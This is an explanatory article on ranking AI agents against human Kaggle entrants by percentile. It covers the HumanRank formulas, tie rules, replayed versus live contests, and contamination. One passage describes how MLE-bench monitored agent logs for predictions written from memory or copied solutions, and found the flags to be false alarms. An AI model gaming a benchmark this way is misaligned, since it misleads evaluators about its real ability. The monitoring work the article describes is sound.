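# Scoring AI by percentile rank among human competitors

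## Background: competitions, leaderboards and the idea of ranking an AI among people

An AI system's percentile rank among human competitors is the percentage of human entrants whose results it beat. If the system beats 800 of the 1,000 human teams in a contest, its percentile rank is 80. Researchers have ranked AI systems against people in programming contests, forecasting tournaments, computer-security competitions and a professional licensing exam. The most detailed evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that has hosted thousands of contests in which people train computer models to make predictions.

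### How a Kaggle competition works

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2017, as Bönisch and Losaria recount in *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). An organisation with a prediction problem (the host) posts the problem and its data on the site, and people compete for prize money, medals and reputation. In one old contest, Bike Sharing Demand, more than 3,000 teams competed to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using facts such as the weather and the day of the week.

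The host divides the data into a training set and a test set. Entrants build a model from the training data, which includes the answers (here, the number of rentals in each hour). For the test data, they receive the weather and the dates, but Kaggle hides the rental numbers. Entrants use the model to predict those numbers and upload the predictions. Kaggle then compares them with the true numbers using a formula the host fixed in advance, called the competition's metric. Higher is better for some metrics, such as accuracy (the share of answers that are right), while lower is better for those that measure error. A result in the competition's metric is a raw score, and the leaderboard lists entrants in order of their scores.

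Entrants can submit repeatedly while the contest is open, up to a daily limit. The limit is often five, as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *MLE-bench* (2024), which describes a set of AI tests made from old Kaggle contests. After each submission, Kaggle returns a score and a place.

A team that submits five times a day for three months sees about 450 scores. If it keeps every change that raised its score, it will overfit, because some of those changes will have suited those particular test rows by chance and will not help on others. To counter this, Kaggle splits the hidden test data into two parts. Scores on one part make up the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the contest. Scores on the other stay secret until the contest closes, when they are published as the private leaderboard, which determines the winners. Each team enters the final ranking with two submissions,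 according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, either two that it picked itself or the two with the best public scores. Another Packt handbook calls the place that entrants see during the contest "only roughly indicative".

The public leaderboard can be a very rough guide to the private one. In the M5 Forecasting competition, entrants predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart, the American retailer. According to Bönisch and Losaria, many of the top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because sales had risen in June in earlier years and the higher forecasts fit the public data. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, and those teams fell down the private leaderboard. This case is extreme. Across the competitions that Bönisch and Losaria examined, private scores differed from public ones by 5 to 10% on average. But where many teams have almost the same score, even a small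 difference in score can move an entrant down hundreds of places. Anyone ranking an AI among the human entrants therefore has to choose a leaderboard, and the private one is the better guide to how well people's models worked on data they had not tuned them to.

### An agent among the entrants

An agent is an AI system that works on a task in many steps. On a Kaggle problem, it writes code, runs it, reads the error messages or the score, and revises the code, repeating this until it submits an answer. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, that runs the code and determines the model's next prompt.

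In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe an early agent of this sort, which they built at the company Weco AI. AIDE stores every solution it has tried in a tree. A fixed rule selects a starting point from the tree, and the language model drafts a new solution, repairs a broken one, or makes a single change to the best one so far. AIDE runs the new code, records its score and repeats the cycle. At the end, it submits the solution that scored best in its own tests.

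In February 2024 Jiang and colleagues submitted AIDE's predictions by hand to Kaggle's Bike Sharing Demand contest, long after it had closed. The entry came 262nd on a leaderboard of 3,243 teams, ahead of 91.92% of them. Those teams are the reference pool, the human entrants a result is ranked against, and 91.92 is AIDE's percentile rank. Kaggle also gives gold, silver and bronze medals for top places in many contests, with cut-offs that depend on the number of teams. In a medal contest of this size, 262nd place would earn a bronze.

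### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced measurement

Specialists in educational testing distinguish two ways to interpret a score. Norm-referenced measurement compares a person with other people, while criterion-referenced measurement compares a performance with a fixed standard. A driving test is criterion-referenced because everyone who can signal, park and stop safely passes, even if that is every candidate that day. The medals in a running race are norm-referenced because the third-fastest runner gets the bronze however slow the race was.

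A percentile among human competitors is norm-referenced, meaning that it depends on who else competed. An agent that beats 800 of 1,000 teams has a percentile rank of 80 whether those teams were beginners or professionals, and whether or not its predictions are accurate enough to use. A raw score is closer to being criterion-referenced, because it compares the predictions with the true answers and stays the same whoever else enters. Someone who knows the problem still has to decide what raw score is good enough.

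A large improvement in score can raise an agent's percentile rank less than a small one does, as a single run in *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The agent had 12 hours for a contest on identifying plant species from leaves. The metric was log loss, an error measure that penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. Early in the run, the agent cut its log loss from 0.446 to 0.237, and its percentile rank rose from 35 to 42. Late in the run, it cut its log loss from 0.083 to 0.030, and its rank rose from 54 to 77. These ranks compare the agent's scores on its own validation data with the human leaderboard. The late rise was larger because nearly a quarter of the human entrants had scores in that narrow range. With a different set of entrants, the same improvement in log loss would have produced a different rise.

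The words "absolute" and "relative" are often used for this distinction, and they can mislead. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 200 Kaggle contests for training and testing agents, reports both raw scores and percentiles, and describes the raw scores as absolute and the percentiles as relative. Later, the paper calls the percentile an absolute measure, in contrast to Elo ratings, which it calculates by comparing AI models in pairs. Both descriptions are defensible, because a percentile among humans stays the same when another AI model is added to the comparison but can change when the humans change. The relative sense is the one that matters when someone reads the percentile as a statement about human-level ability.

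### MLE-bench

Much of the work on agents and Kaggle uses MLE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Chan and colleagues built at OpenAI. They started with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded Kaggle's less strictly vetted "Community" category, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. These had almost $2 million in prizes and covered subjects from mRNA vaccine breakdown to reading ancient scrolls. For each contest, the benchmark includes the task description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the private leaderboard. Chan and colleagues used the private leaderboard because they had found that Kaggle entries sometimes overfit to the public one. In their main experiments, an agent had up to 24 hours to produce a file of predictions, and the grader compared its score with those of the original human competitors. Their main measure was the medal rate, the share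 of attempts that earn at least a bronze. The best agent they tested in 2024 reached 16.9%. A smaller and cheaper version, MLE-bench Lite, contains the 22 contests they judged easiest, where an experienced engineer could reach a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time.

### How the percentile caught on

Percentiles become attractive once an agent has attempted more than one contest. The average of a log loss of 0.03, an accuracy of 91% and an error of 4,000 dollars is meaningless, and Chan and colleagues wrote that raw scores are hard to combine because the metrics vary. Percentiles put every contest on one scale, with the same direction and end points. The way percentiles are calculated spreads the human entrants from the bottom of that scale to the top in every contest, whatever the metric.

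Jiang and colleagues made this argument for their measure, "Exceeds % of humans". They first released results with it in April 2024, some months before MLE-bench appeared. On 16 contests with tabular data, AIDE beat 51.38% of the human entrants on average. H2O, a conventional program for automating machine learning, beat 35.34%, and a person working with ChatGPT beat 41.17%. Jiang and colleagues also valued the measure because it is fine-grained enough for even one run on one task to give an informative number. They thought readers would find it easy to interpret, which is only partly true, because a reader who knows nothing about the entrants cannot tell how much skill it takes to beat half of them.

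In May 2025 Qiang and colleagues gave the percentile a second use. Their version, HumanRank, served as the reward in MLE-Dojo, the signal a learning system gets about how well it has done. A medal is a poor reward for an agent that is still far from winning one, because most of its improvements would bring no reward. HumanRank rises each time the agent overtakes more people. An improvement that overtakes nobody leaves it unchanged, although Qiang and colleagues wrote that a better raw score always goes with a higher HumanRank. The best of the eight models they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 62 on the MLE-bench Lite contests and between 38 and 43 on their three other groups of tasks.

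In March 2026, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, made the percentile the primary metric for a research agent they had developed at Meta. They still reported medals, but considered the percentile less sensitive to noise and better at showing progress on hard tasks. On 30 contests from MLE-bench, their agent averaged a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the strongest rival. In July, *Frontis-MA1* reported the same kind of figure alongside the medal rate, calling it Human Rank and using a scale from 0 to 1.

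By November 2026, a report could give a percentile as its only result on a benchmark. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities and research institutes, does this for MLE-bench Lite. It gives the model a HumanRank of 90.3, against 80.7 to 89.2 for the five other models in its main comparison, and omits the medal rate, which the benchmark's makers had chosen as the headline measure. It takes its definition of HumanRank from *Frontis-MA1*, and both reports include a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on MLE-bench Lite with 12 hours for each task. *Frontis-MA1* ran the model in OpenAI's Codex harness and reported 0.8891, or about 89. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code and reported 80.7. Other settings may have differed too, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. But the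 gap of eight points is almost as wide as the range across all six models in the Sage comparison, so a percentile of this kind describes a model together with its harness and computing budget, not the model alone.

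## Turning a place on the leaderboard into a number

First, a grading program compares the agent's predictions with the hidden answers and produces a raw score. The researchers then rank that score among the human scores. The agent's place is one more than the number of teams with better scores, so an agent with four teams ahead of it is fifth. Finally, the researchers convert the place into a percentage.

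The evaluator must first choose which of the agent's attempts to grade. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a second AI model to predict what a program will print without running it. It graded the submission from each run that had scored best on the agent's own validation data. Qiang and colleagues ran each model twice on every task and kept the better result, which gives a number at least as high as the average of the two.

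### The formulas

Qiang and colleagues calculate HumanRank as 1 − p/N, where p is the agent's place and N is the number of entries on the leaderboard. Fifth place among 50 gives 1 − 5/50 = 0.90, or 90.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Jiang and colleagues write their measure as 100(1 − q), where q is the quantile of the agent's score on the leaderboard. Their results show that q is the place divided by the number of teams, so this is the same formula as HumanRank. For the bike-rental contest, q is 262/3,243 = 0.0808, which gives AIDE's 91.92. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) also use the formula in *AgentGA* to score a system that runs successive generations of agents and passes the work of the better ones on to the next. They tested the system on AIDE's 16 tabular contests, so they could compare its average of 71.13 directly with AIDE's original 51.38.

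Hambardzumyan and colleagues use (N − p)/(N − 1), which gives 45/49, or 91.8%, for fifth place among 50. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025), a benchmark of 20 medical-imaging challenges, uses 1 − (p − 1)/N, where N is the number of human competitors, which gives 92.0%. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) use the equivalent formula (N + 1 − p)/N in *AgentDS Technical Report*, which describes a data-science competition they organised.

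| Place | 1 − p/N | (N − p)/(N − 1) | 1 − (p − 1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of 50 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5th of 50 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| 50th of 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 1st of 1,000 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5th of 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1,000th of 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Fifth place on a leaderboard of 50 human teams can correctly be reported as 90.0%, 91.8% or 92.0%. A human team in fifth place beat 45 others, which is 90.0% of all 50 teams (including itself) and 91.8% of its 49 opponents. An agent added to the leaderboard in fifth place has four human teams ahead of it, so it beat 46 of the 50, or 92.0%.

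### Whether the agent counts in N

If a percentile rank is the share of the human pool that the agent beat, then 1 − (p − 1)/N is exact, provided N counts only the humans. The formula (N − p)/(N − 1) gives the same answer if N includes the agent. For example, fifth place among 51 entries gives 46/50, or 92.0 again.

The formula 1 − p/N doesn't quite work for an agent added to a human leaderboard, whether or not N counts the agent. If there are 50 humans and the agent finishes last, in 51st place, its percentile is −2 with N = 50. Setting N to 51 raises that to 0, but an agent that beats everyone gets 98.0 rather than 100.

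With the same N, the results of 1 − p/N and 1 − (p − 1)/N differ by 1/N, the value of a single place. On a large leaderboard the difference is negligible. AIDE's 91.92, for example, would become 91.95. The competition that Luo and colleagues ran had 29 teams, so one place is worth 3.4 points. The best AI-only entry, a data-analysis tool named MorphMind, ranked ninth on overall score, which gives a percentile of 69.0, 71.4 or 72.4, depending on the formula. Kenia and colleagues compare each agent with at most ten human competitors. An agent that beat all ten would score 100 on their formula and 90 on HumanRank's. A percentile from a pool that small means little unless the formula is reported with it.

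Two groups can also use the same formula but have different lowest scores. Kenia and colleagues count the agent as an extra entrant, so it can place 11th against ten humans and score zero. Luo and colleagues rank the competitors among themselves, so the last of N gets 1/N. They chose this to reserve zero for a team that submitted nothing to a problem.

The place may not be a whole number. Medical-imaging challenges often have several metrics, and Kenia and colleagues rank the agent on each, average the places and put the average into the formula. Against ten humans, an agent that came fifth on one metric and eighth on another would have an average place of 6.5 and a percentile of 45, which is the mean of the shares of humans it beat on each metric (60% and 30%). The agent might beat a different share of humans in the overall standings.

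### Ties

The choice of formula changes a percentile by at most the equivalent of one place on the leaderboard, but ties can change it by far more, even in a very large contest.

Kaggle's Aerial Cactus Identification contest asked entrants to tell which aerial photographs contained a cactus. Its metric, AUC, reaches its maximum of 1.0 when a model rates every photograph with a cactus above every photograph without one. Ko and colleagues point out that 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score. An agent that also got a perfect score would tie with those teams and beat the other 1,071. Its percentile would be 87.7 if ties count as losses, 100 if they count as wins, and 93.9 if each counts as half a win, which is (1,071 + 75)/1,221.

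Ko and colleagues count only the teams that the agent beat outright, so no agent can get more than 87.7 in this contest. A submission that scored 0.99996 would also get 87.7, because it would beat the same 1,071 teams as a perfect submission, though it would lose to the other 150 instead of tying with them. Under Kaggle's medal rules, the perfect submission wins gold and the near-perfect one wins no medal.

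The highest possible percentile varies from contest to contest. In the leaf-classification contest, 24 of 1,596 teams had a perfect log loss of zero. Another perfect entry there would get 98.5 if only outright wins count, 99.2 if ties count as half a win, and 100 if ties count as wins.

A formula that starts from a place still needs a rule for what place a tied agent gets. If all 151 perfect entries in the cactus contest share first place, p is 1 and the agent's percentile is 99.9 or 100. If the agent ranks below everyone it tied with, p is 151 and the percentile falls to about 87.7. Hambardzumyan and colleagues specify an ordinal rank, which in strict usage gives every entry a different place and so requires a rule for ordering tied entries. Luo and colleagues break ties in overall score by ranking the team with fewer submissions higher and, if that is equal too, the team that finished earlier.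 Under a rule based on time, an agent that enters an old contest loses every tie.

Another solution is to give tied entries the average of the places they occupy, as *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) does when it ranks AI agents against each other on medical prediction tasks. In the cactus contest, the tied entries would occupy places 1 to 151. Their average place would be 76, which gives a percentile rank of 1 − 75/1,221, or 93.9%. Averaging the places has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win.

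Counting a tie as half a win is also the usual convention in statistics. It keeps the average percentile of the human entrants at exactly 50 regardless of ties, as long as each entrant counts as tied with itself. If only outright wins count, ties pull that average down. The drawback of half wins is that 93.9 is no longer the percentage of teams the agent beat, and a reader who assumes it is will credit the agent with 75 wins it did not have. Either convention is reasonable, but two papers that use different ones can report the same perfect score as 87.7 and 93.9.

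### Failed submissions

An agent that crashes, runs out of time or writes a file the grader cannot read gets no leaderboard place to convert into a percentile. Submission rules are often strict. *Auto-MD-bench* requires exactly the right columns, every test-set identifier with no duplicates, and probabilities between 0 and 1. All 12 invalid submissions came from one agent, AI Scientist v2. Five had malformed columns for survival predictions, five had the wrong rows for patients' hours, and two had wrong identifiers. Such faults are weak evidence of how good the underlying predictions were.

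Researchers can score a failed run as zero or leave it out. Kenia and colleagues give it zero. Ko and colleagues do too, but they also publish averages over valid submissions alone. In one set of runs, their baseline agent averaged 36.9 with the zeros and 47.0 without them.

Scoring a failed run as zero holds AI to a harsher standard than the human entrants faced. People who never produce a valid file do not appear on the leaderboard, so their failures do not lower the human results. More than 400 people or teams registered for the competition that Luo and colleagues ran, but the comparison pool includes only the 29 teams that submitted successfully. Most of the formulas also give a crash the same score as last place, even though a last-place entry at least has a working model.

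Still, scoring a failed run as zero is probably the better default. Someone who needs predictions gets nothing from a failed run. Leaving failures out would also reward an agent for failing on the contests where it would have ranked low. The share of valid submissions should then appear beside the percentile, so readers can tell an agent that often fails from one that reliably produces mediocre work.

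### Public or private leaderboard

The same predictions can have different percentiles on the public and private leaderboards. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues also prefer it, but they use the public one when no private one is available, so their averages can mix the two kinds of ranking.

Qiang and colleagues calculate HumanRank separately on the public and private leaderboards and take the mean, to avoid bias between the two. An agent that would come 100th of 1,000 on the public leaderboard and 300th of 1,000 on the private one has percentiles of 90 and 70, so its HumanRank is 80. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same calculation to test models on MLE-Dojo in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, and added that the public and private test data may differ in distribution.

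Using the private leaderboard alone seems better than averaging it with the public one. Averaging makes the result depend less on how the host happened to split the data, but it includes the public scores, which people had months to tune. An agent that had no such chance will tend to rank lower against them.

That advantage depends on the agent having no feedback from the private leaderboard. MLE-Dojo returns the raw score and HumanRank after each submission, and the agent may submit as often as it likes within its 15 steps. Since HumanRank includes the private leaderboard, the agent can revise its work using a ranking that human competitors could not see until the contest closed. This is useful for training an agent, but it favours the agent in a comparison with people.

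### Teams, submissions and "top x%"

Descriptions of N vary too. Tan and colleagues count teams, Qiang and colleagues refer to submissions on the leaderboard, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues refer to total entries. These numbers are equal on an ordinary Kaggle leaderboard because each team has one row.

The agent's percentile would be different if it were ranked against every uploaded file instead of each team's best. Suppose 1,000 teams upload 20 files each, and the agent comes 100th when ranked against each team's best file. If half the files from the 99 teams ahead of it beat the agent, then 990 of the 20,000 files are ahead. The agent's percentile rises from about 90 to about 95, with no change in its predictions, because the pool now includes people's early and abandoned attempts.

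Competition rules and research papers often reverse the scale and give a result as "top x%", where x is 100 × p/N. Fifth place out of 50 is in the top 10%, AIDE's 262nd place is in the top 8.1%, and MorphMind's ninth place among 29 teams is in the top 31%. Lower numbers are better on this scale but worse on the percentile scale, so an entry in the top 10% is near the top of the field, while one at the 10th percentile is near the bottom.

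The direction is easy to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues' table of AIDE's 16 contests has a column for whether AIDE finished above the human median, and its entries are reversed. The bike-rental contest, where AIDE beat 91.92% of the teams, is marked "False", and a contest where it beat 12.98% is marked "True". The 50% total at the foot of the column is still correct because AIDE was above the median in exactly eight of the 16 contests.

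## Replaying a finished competition

Most of the percentiles above come from replays, in which researchers run an AI on a finished competition and rank its score on the old leaderboard. Scoring requires the answers to the test data, which Kaggle often keeps secret even after a contest ends. Researchers can either build a new test set from data whose answers are public or send the AI's predictions to Kaggle, which still grades late entries.

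### Building a new test set

For most contests in MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set and left the rest for the agent to train on. They kept the original test set in a few contests where its answers were available, including one on detecting insults in online comments. The benchmark's own grader, not Kaggle's, scores the agent's predictions. Qiang and colleagues used the same approach in MLE-Dojo, which takes 68 of its contests from MLE-bench.

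The 10% rule had exceptions. For a contest on New York taxi fares, a tenth of the training data would have been 5.5 million rides, but the original test set had 9,914, so Chan and colleagues used that number instead. The contest on reading ancient scrolls had only three training samples, and one of them became the whole test set.

In a replay of this kind, the human scores and the agent's score come from different test sets. To keep the two comparable, Chan and colleagues chose contests whose training and test data came from the same distribution, so that part of the training data could replace the hidden data. They checked that the host's sample submission, a file that shows entrants the required format, scored about the same on the old and new test sets. They also confirmed that sample and "gold" submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

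These checks would catch a grading error, or a new test set with a very different mix of answers. They are less informative about competitive entries, because a sample submission usually contains placeholder predictions (in one chemistry contest, every prediction in the sample is 0.0). A closer check would be to rerun some of the human entrants' published code on the new test set and see whether it kept its rank.

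### How a new test set can move an agent many places

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, object that the human entries would have scored differently on the new test sets, while the medal thresholds still come from the old ones. They add that in about 30% of MLE-bench contests, and about half of those in MLE-bench Lite, the best human score is less than 3% away from the bronze medal threshold. Their objection concerns medals, but it also applies to percentiles, since every human score on the leaderboard is a threshold that the agent either passes or misses.

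Suppose that 1,000 teams entered a competition scored by accuracy. Two hundred teams scored above 0.955, and another 300 were spread evenly between 0.945 and 0.955, or 30 teams in every 0.001. An agent whose model is right 95% of the time in the long run should have 350 teams ahead of it and a percentile rank of 65.

Its score also depends on which rows the test set contains. With 12,000 rows, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 12,000), or about 0.002. If the agent scores 0.952 by luck, it gains 60 places and its percentile rank is 71, while bad luck of the same size drops it 60 places, to a percentile rank of 59. With 3,000 rows, the standard deviation doubles to 0.004, which is 120 places in either direction.

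The original competitors also had good and bad luck, but they shared much of it. If the hidden test set contained unusually easy rows, everyone's accuracy rose and the ranking barely changed. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time, and on 2% of rows one is right and the other wrong. On a shared test set of 12,000 rows, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.0013. If each model has its own test set of that size, the standard deviation is 0.0028, more than twice as large.

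Real test sets can be much smaller than the one in this example. The leaf-classification contest had 990 training leaves and 594 test leaves, so a new test set made from 10% of the training leaves has about 99. If an agent gives the correct species a probability of only 1% on one of them, that leaf alone adds 0.047 to its log loss. That is most of the distance between 0.030 and 0.083. Nearly a quarter of the human entrants scored in that range, so one such mistake could put an agent behind most of them.

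Random shifts of this kind largely cancel out over 75 contests, and Chan and colleagues wrote that they expected scores to be comparable "especially on average". The effect of setting aside part of the training data does not cancel out, because it always leaves the agent with less to learn from than the human entrants had. The agent usually loses a tenth of the data, which may matter little, but in a contest on kidney images it had five training images where people had eight.

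### Submitting late to Kaggle

A late entry avoids the problem of different test sets, because Kaggle grades it on the same hidden rows as the human entries. AIDE's bike-rental result came from a late entry.

Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, mainly at Huawei, used late entries on a larger scale in *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), testing an agent called Agent K on 81 contests. They chose Kaggle's own grading partly because they doubted that a high rank on MLE-bench's new test sets would carry over to the original leaderboard.

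Agent K downloads the data, writes and tests its code, and submits predictions through Kaggle's programming interface. Kaggle gives late entries both a public and a private score, so an evaluator could report the submission with the best private score. Human entrants had to choose without seeing the private scores, so Grosnit and colleagues selected Agent K's submissions by public score, up to the number the contest allowed, and counted the best private score among those. Their percentile rank counts ties as wins. Agent K's median percentile rank was about 83 across the 69 contests in which they compared it with other agents.

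Google researchers used late entries while developing ERA, a system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). In ERA, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. A search rule picks which version to rewrite next, favouring versions that have scored well or have rarely been rewritten. The researchers submitted ERA's work to 16 of Kaggle's 2023 "playground" competitions, which are simpler than the main contests and attract thousands of people. ERA had a higher average percentile than AIDE or the best of 1,000 separate attempts by a language model.

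ERA's percentile is weak evidence of how it would do in a new contest, because it comes from the public leaderboard and because Aygün and colleagues used the same 16 contests to design the system. They tried many alternatives, kept the one that performed best overall on these contests, and also tuned the search rule on them. Some of those choices probably suited these contests by chance, just as a human team can overfit to the public leaderboard. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on separate scientific problems, so this limits what the percentile shows but doesn't affect their main results.

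### Time, computing power and feedback

In every replay, the agents' working conditions differ from those of the human competitors. Grosnit and colleagues write that they evaluated Agent K "under the same conditions as human Kaggle participants", but this is true only of the grading. The agents had fixed limits, while people often have weeks or months for a contest. Kaggle offers a free graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory, but many entrants use their own hardware. The leaderboard does not record how many hours entrants worked or what computers they used.

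| Set-up | Time for each contest | GPU | Score feedback during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 24 hours | One, with 24 GB | None |
| MLE-Dojo | 12 hours, 15 steps | Up to 32 GB | Raw score and HumanRank |
| Agent K | 2 days for tables, 4 days for images or text | One, with 32 GB | Public leaderboard score |

The short time limit favours the humans. When Chan and colleagues gave AIDE, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. But the humans' advantage is smaller than the difference in time suggests, because an agent works quickly and without breaks. In its 24 hours on MLE-bench, AIDE could generate up to 500 solutions, slightly more than the 450 or so submissions a human team can make in three months.

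AIDE, running OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of contests with a single attempt, and in 34.1% when any one of eight attempts could count. The second figure overstates how well AIDE compares with people, because finding the successful attempt requires the private scores. A human team could also try eight approaches, but it would have to choose among them without knowing those scores.

Adding GPUs made little difference to the agents of 2024. AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of contests with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt by the agent to use the second. The same hardware could limit a more capable agent that trains larger models.

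MLE-bench also favours the humans by giving its agents no score feedback. The agents can check whether a file is valid but not how well it scores, so they have to judge their work on training data they have held back. Human entrants did that too, but they also got a public score after each submission.

### Later tools

Agents in a replay can use software and pretrained models that did not exist when the human entrants competed. A pretrained model has learned general patterns from a large dataset, so an entrant only has to adapt it to the problem. Grosnit and colleagues give the example of MaxViT, an image model released in September 2022. Agent K can use it in a contest that closed years earlier.

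Grosnit and colleagues tried to measure this advantage. Agent K had 29 results good enough for a medal under Kaggle's rules, including some in contests that awarded none. When the researchers removed every submission that relied on a model released after the contest's deadline, 19 of the 29 remained, so about a third of the results depended on later models.

That fraction could overstate the agent's whole advantage, because the control removes a submission entirely when an agent without the new model might have found another good solution. It could also be too low, since the control doesn't remove the agent's other hindsight. The language model that writes the code learned from years of later tutorials, research papers and discussions, including advice on how to use the older tools well.

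Audran-Reiss and colleagues report that their agents outperformed the best human submissions in the insult-detection contest, which is more than ten years old. MLE-bench kept the contest's original test set, so a change of test set cannot explain the result. Better language models are a likely explanation, since the entrants had much weaker tools for analysing text. However, the test answers are public, so an AI model might have seen them in training.

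In experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, agents won medals in older contests but rarely in those after 2022. This would be expected if much of the agents' advantage came from later tools, because the humans in recent contests had similar ones. But Chan and colleagues note that recent contests are often harder, which would produce the same pattern. Old leaderboards also understate how well people would do today.

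### Published solutions and memorised answers

After a Kaggle contest closes, the winners often explain their methods in the discussion forum, and many entrants publish their code. A language model trained on those pages may be able to use methods already shown to work in that contest, which no human entrant could do at the start. Researchers call it contamination when a test score is too high because the model's training data included material about the test.

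A model may even have seen the answers in a rebuilt test set, since they come from the competition's training data, which anyone could download. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic contest when given the first few. A late entry is safer because the answers usually remain secret, but the model can still use methods it remembers.

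MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to look up solutions or write predictions from memory, and require the predictions to come from a model the agent has trained. Chan and colleagues used another language model to search the agents' logs for violations. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as possibly written by hand, but human reviewers found these were all false alarms. A plagiarism detector compared the medal-winning code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each contest, and no submission passed the 60% similarity threshold for suspected copying.

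Code can look original and still follow a winner's strategy, so Chan and colleagues ran two further tests on GPT-4o. In one, they measured how familiar its base model was with each contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which were typically by winners. They calculated the average probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the text, which tends to be higher for text in its training data. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. This is evidence against a large effect from memorising particular contests, but a model that had learned something useful from all of them could do better on every contest without producing a correlation.

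For the other test, they rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to remove the contest's name, any mention of Kaggle and other unnecessary text. If the agent had been recognising contests and recalling their solutions, this should have lowered its medal rate. The rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a drop of about two points, or a quarter of the agent's medals. The rewritten descriptions also kept identifying details. The one for the chemistry contest still includes the term "scalar_coupling_constant" and the original file and column names, which a model that had read about the contest could recognise.

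Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on their results, but said that their tests could not guarantee the same for future models. This caution applies to the scores near 90 that researchers reported on MLE-bench Lite in 2026, because those scores come from much newer models than GPT-4o.

Grosnit and colleagues tested Agent K on two playground contests that ended after its language model's training data did. Agent K beat more than 88% of the entrants in each of them. One ended in May 2024, and the other, added in a revision of the paper, ended in June 2025. The training data for the newest model they used ran to the end of 2023, so the model cannot have learned the winning solutions in training. This is stronger evidence than a rewritten description, but it shows only that Agent K can do well without having seen the solutions. Estimating how much contamination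 adds to its other results would require its average percentile in similar contests from before and after the cut-off.

### What a replayed percentile can claim

A percentile of 80 from a late entry to the private leaderboard means that the agent's predictions beat the final scores of 80% of the human entrants. With a rebuilt test set, the percentile is an estimate, and it is more reliable as an average over many contests than for any one of them. Neither kind of replay shows that the agent is a better data scientist than 80% of those people, or that it would have beaten them if it had entered at the time.

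No fixed correction would make a replayed percentile a fair comparison with people, because the balance of advantages varies by contest. In an old contest on photographs or text, the agent's access to pretrained models released after the contest may well outweigh its short time limit. In a recent contest with little published about it, the human competitors' extra time and feedback from the public leaderboard could matter more.

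Comparisons between agents are more reliable than comparisons with people. As Grosnit and colleagues point out, two agents replaying the same contest can use the same modern tools, so the gap between their percentiles does not depend on which tools the human competitors lacked. Contamination can still affect the gap if one agent's language model finished training before the winning solutions appeared and the other's finished afterwards.

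## Entering a live competition

In a live entry, an AI competes against people in a competition that is still open. This avoids several weaknesses of a replay, because the AI and the people are scored on the same hidden test data and have the same current tools, and no winner has published a solution yet.

Entering a live competition leaves other differences between the AI and the human entrants. The AI may have more computing power or make far more attempts, and its developers may have spent weeks preparing it. The rules may forbid human entrants from working the way the AI does. Some human entrants may also use AI themselves, which was not a concern on the older leaderboards that many replays use.

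### CoMind in eight open Kaggle contests

In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered eight Kaggle contests that were still running. Their system, also called CoMind, is a group of cooperating agents. Some agents read the code and forum posts shared by human entrants and propose ideas, while up to four others turn the ideas into programs in parallel. The system ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, with one GPU and at most 24 hours for each contest. The researchers then submitted its predictions to Kaggle.

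| Contest | Place | Teams | Percentile rank (1 − p/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 99.8 |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 97.5 |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 95.6 |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 94.1 |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 90.2 |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 89.1 |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 88.1 |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 86.8 |

Li and colleagues report that CoMind outperformed 92.6% of the human competitors on average. They describe its rankings as "live leaderboard positions" in ongoing contests, and the paper's main text gives no final rankings. The percentiles therefore probably come from the public leaderboard partway through each contest.

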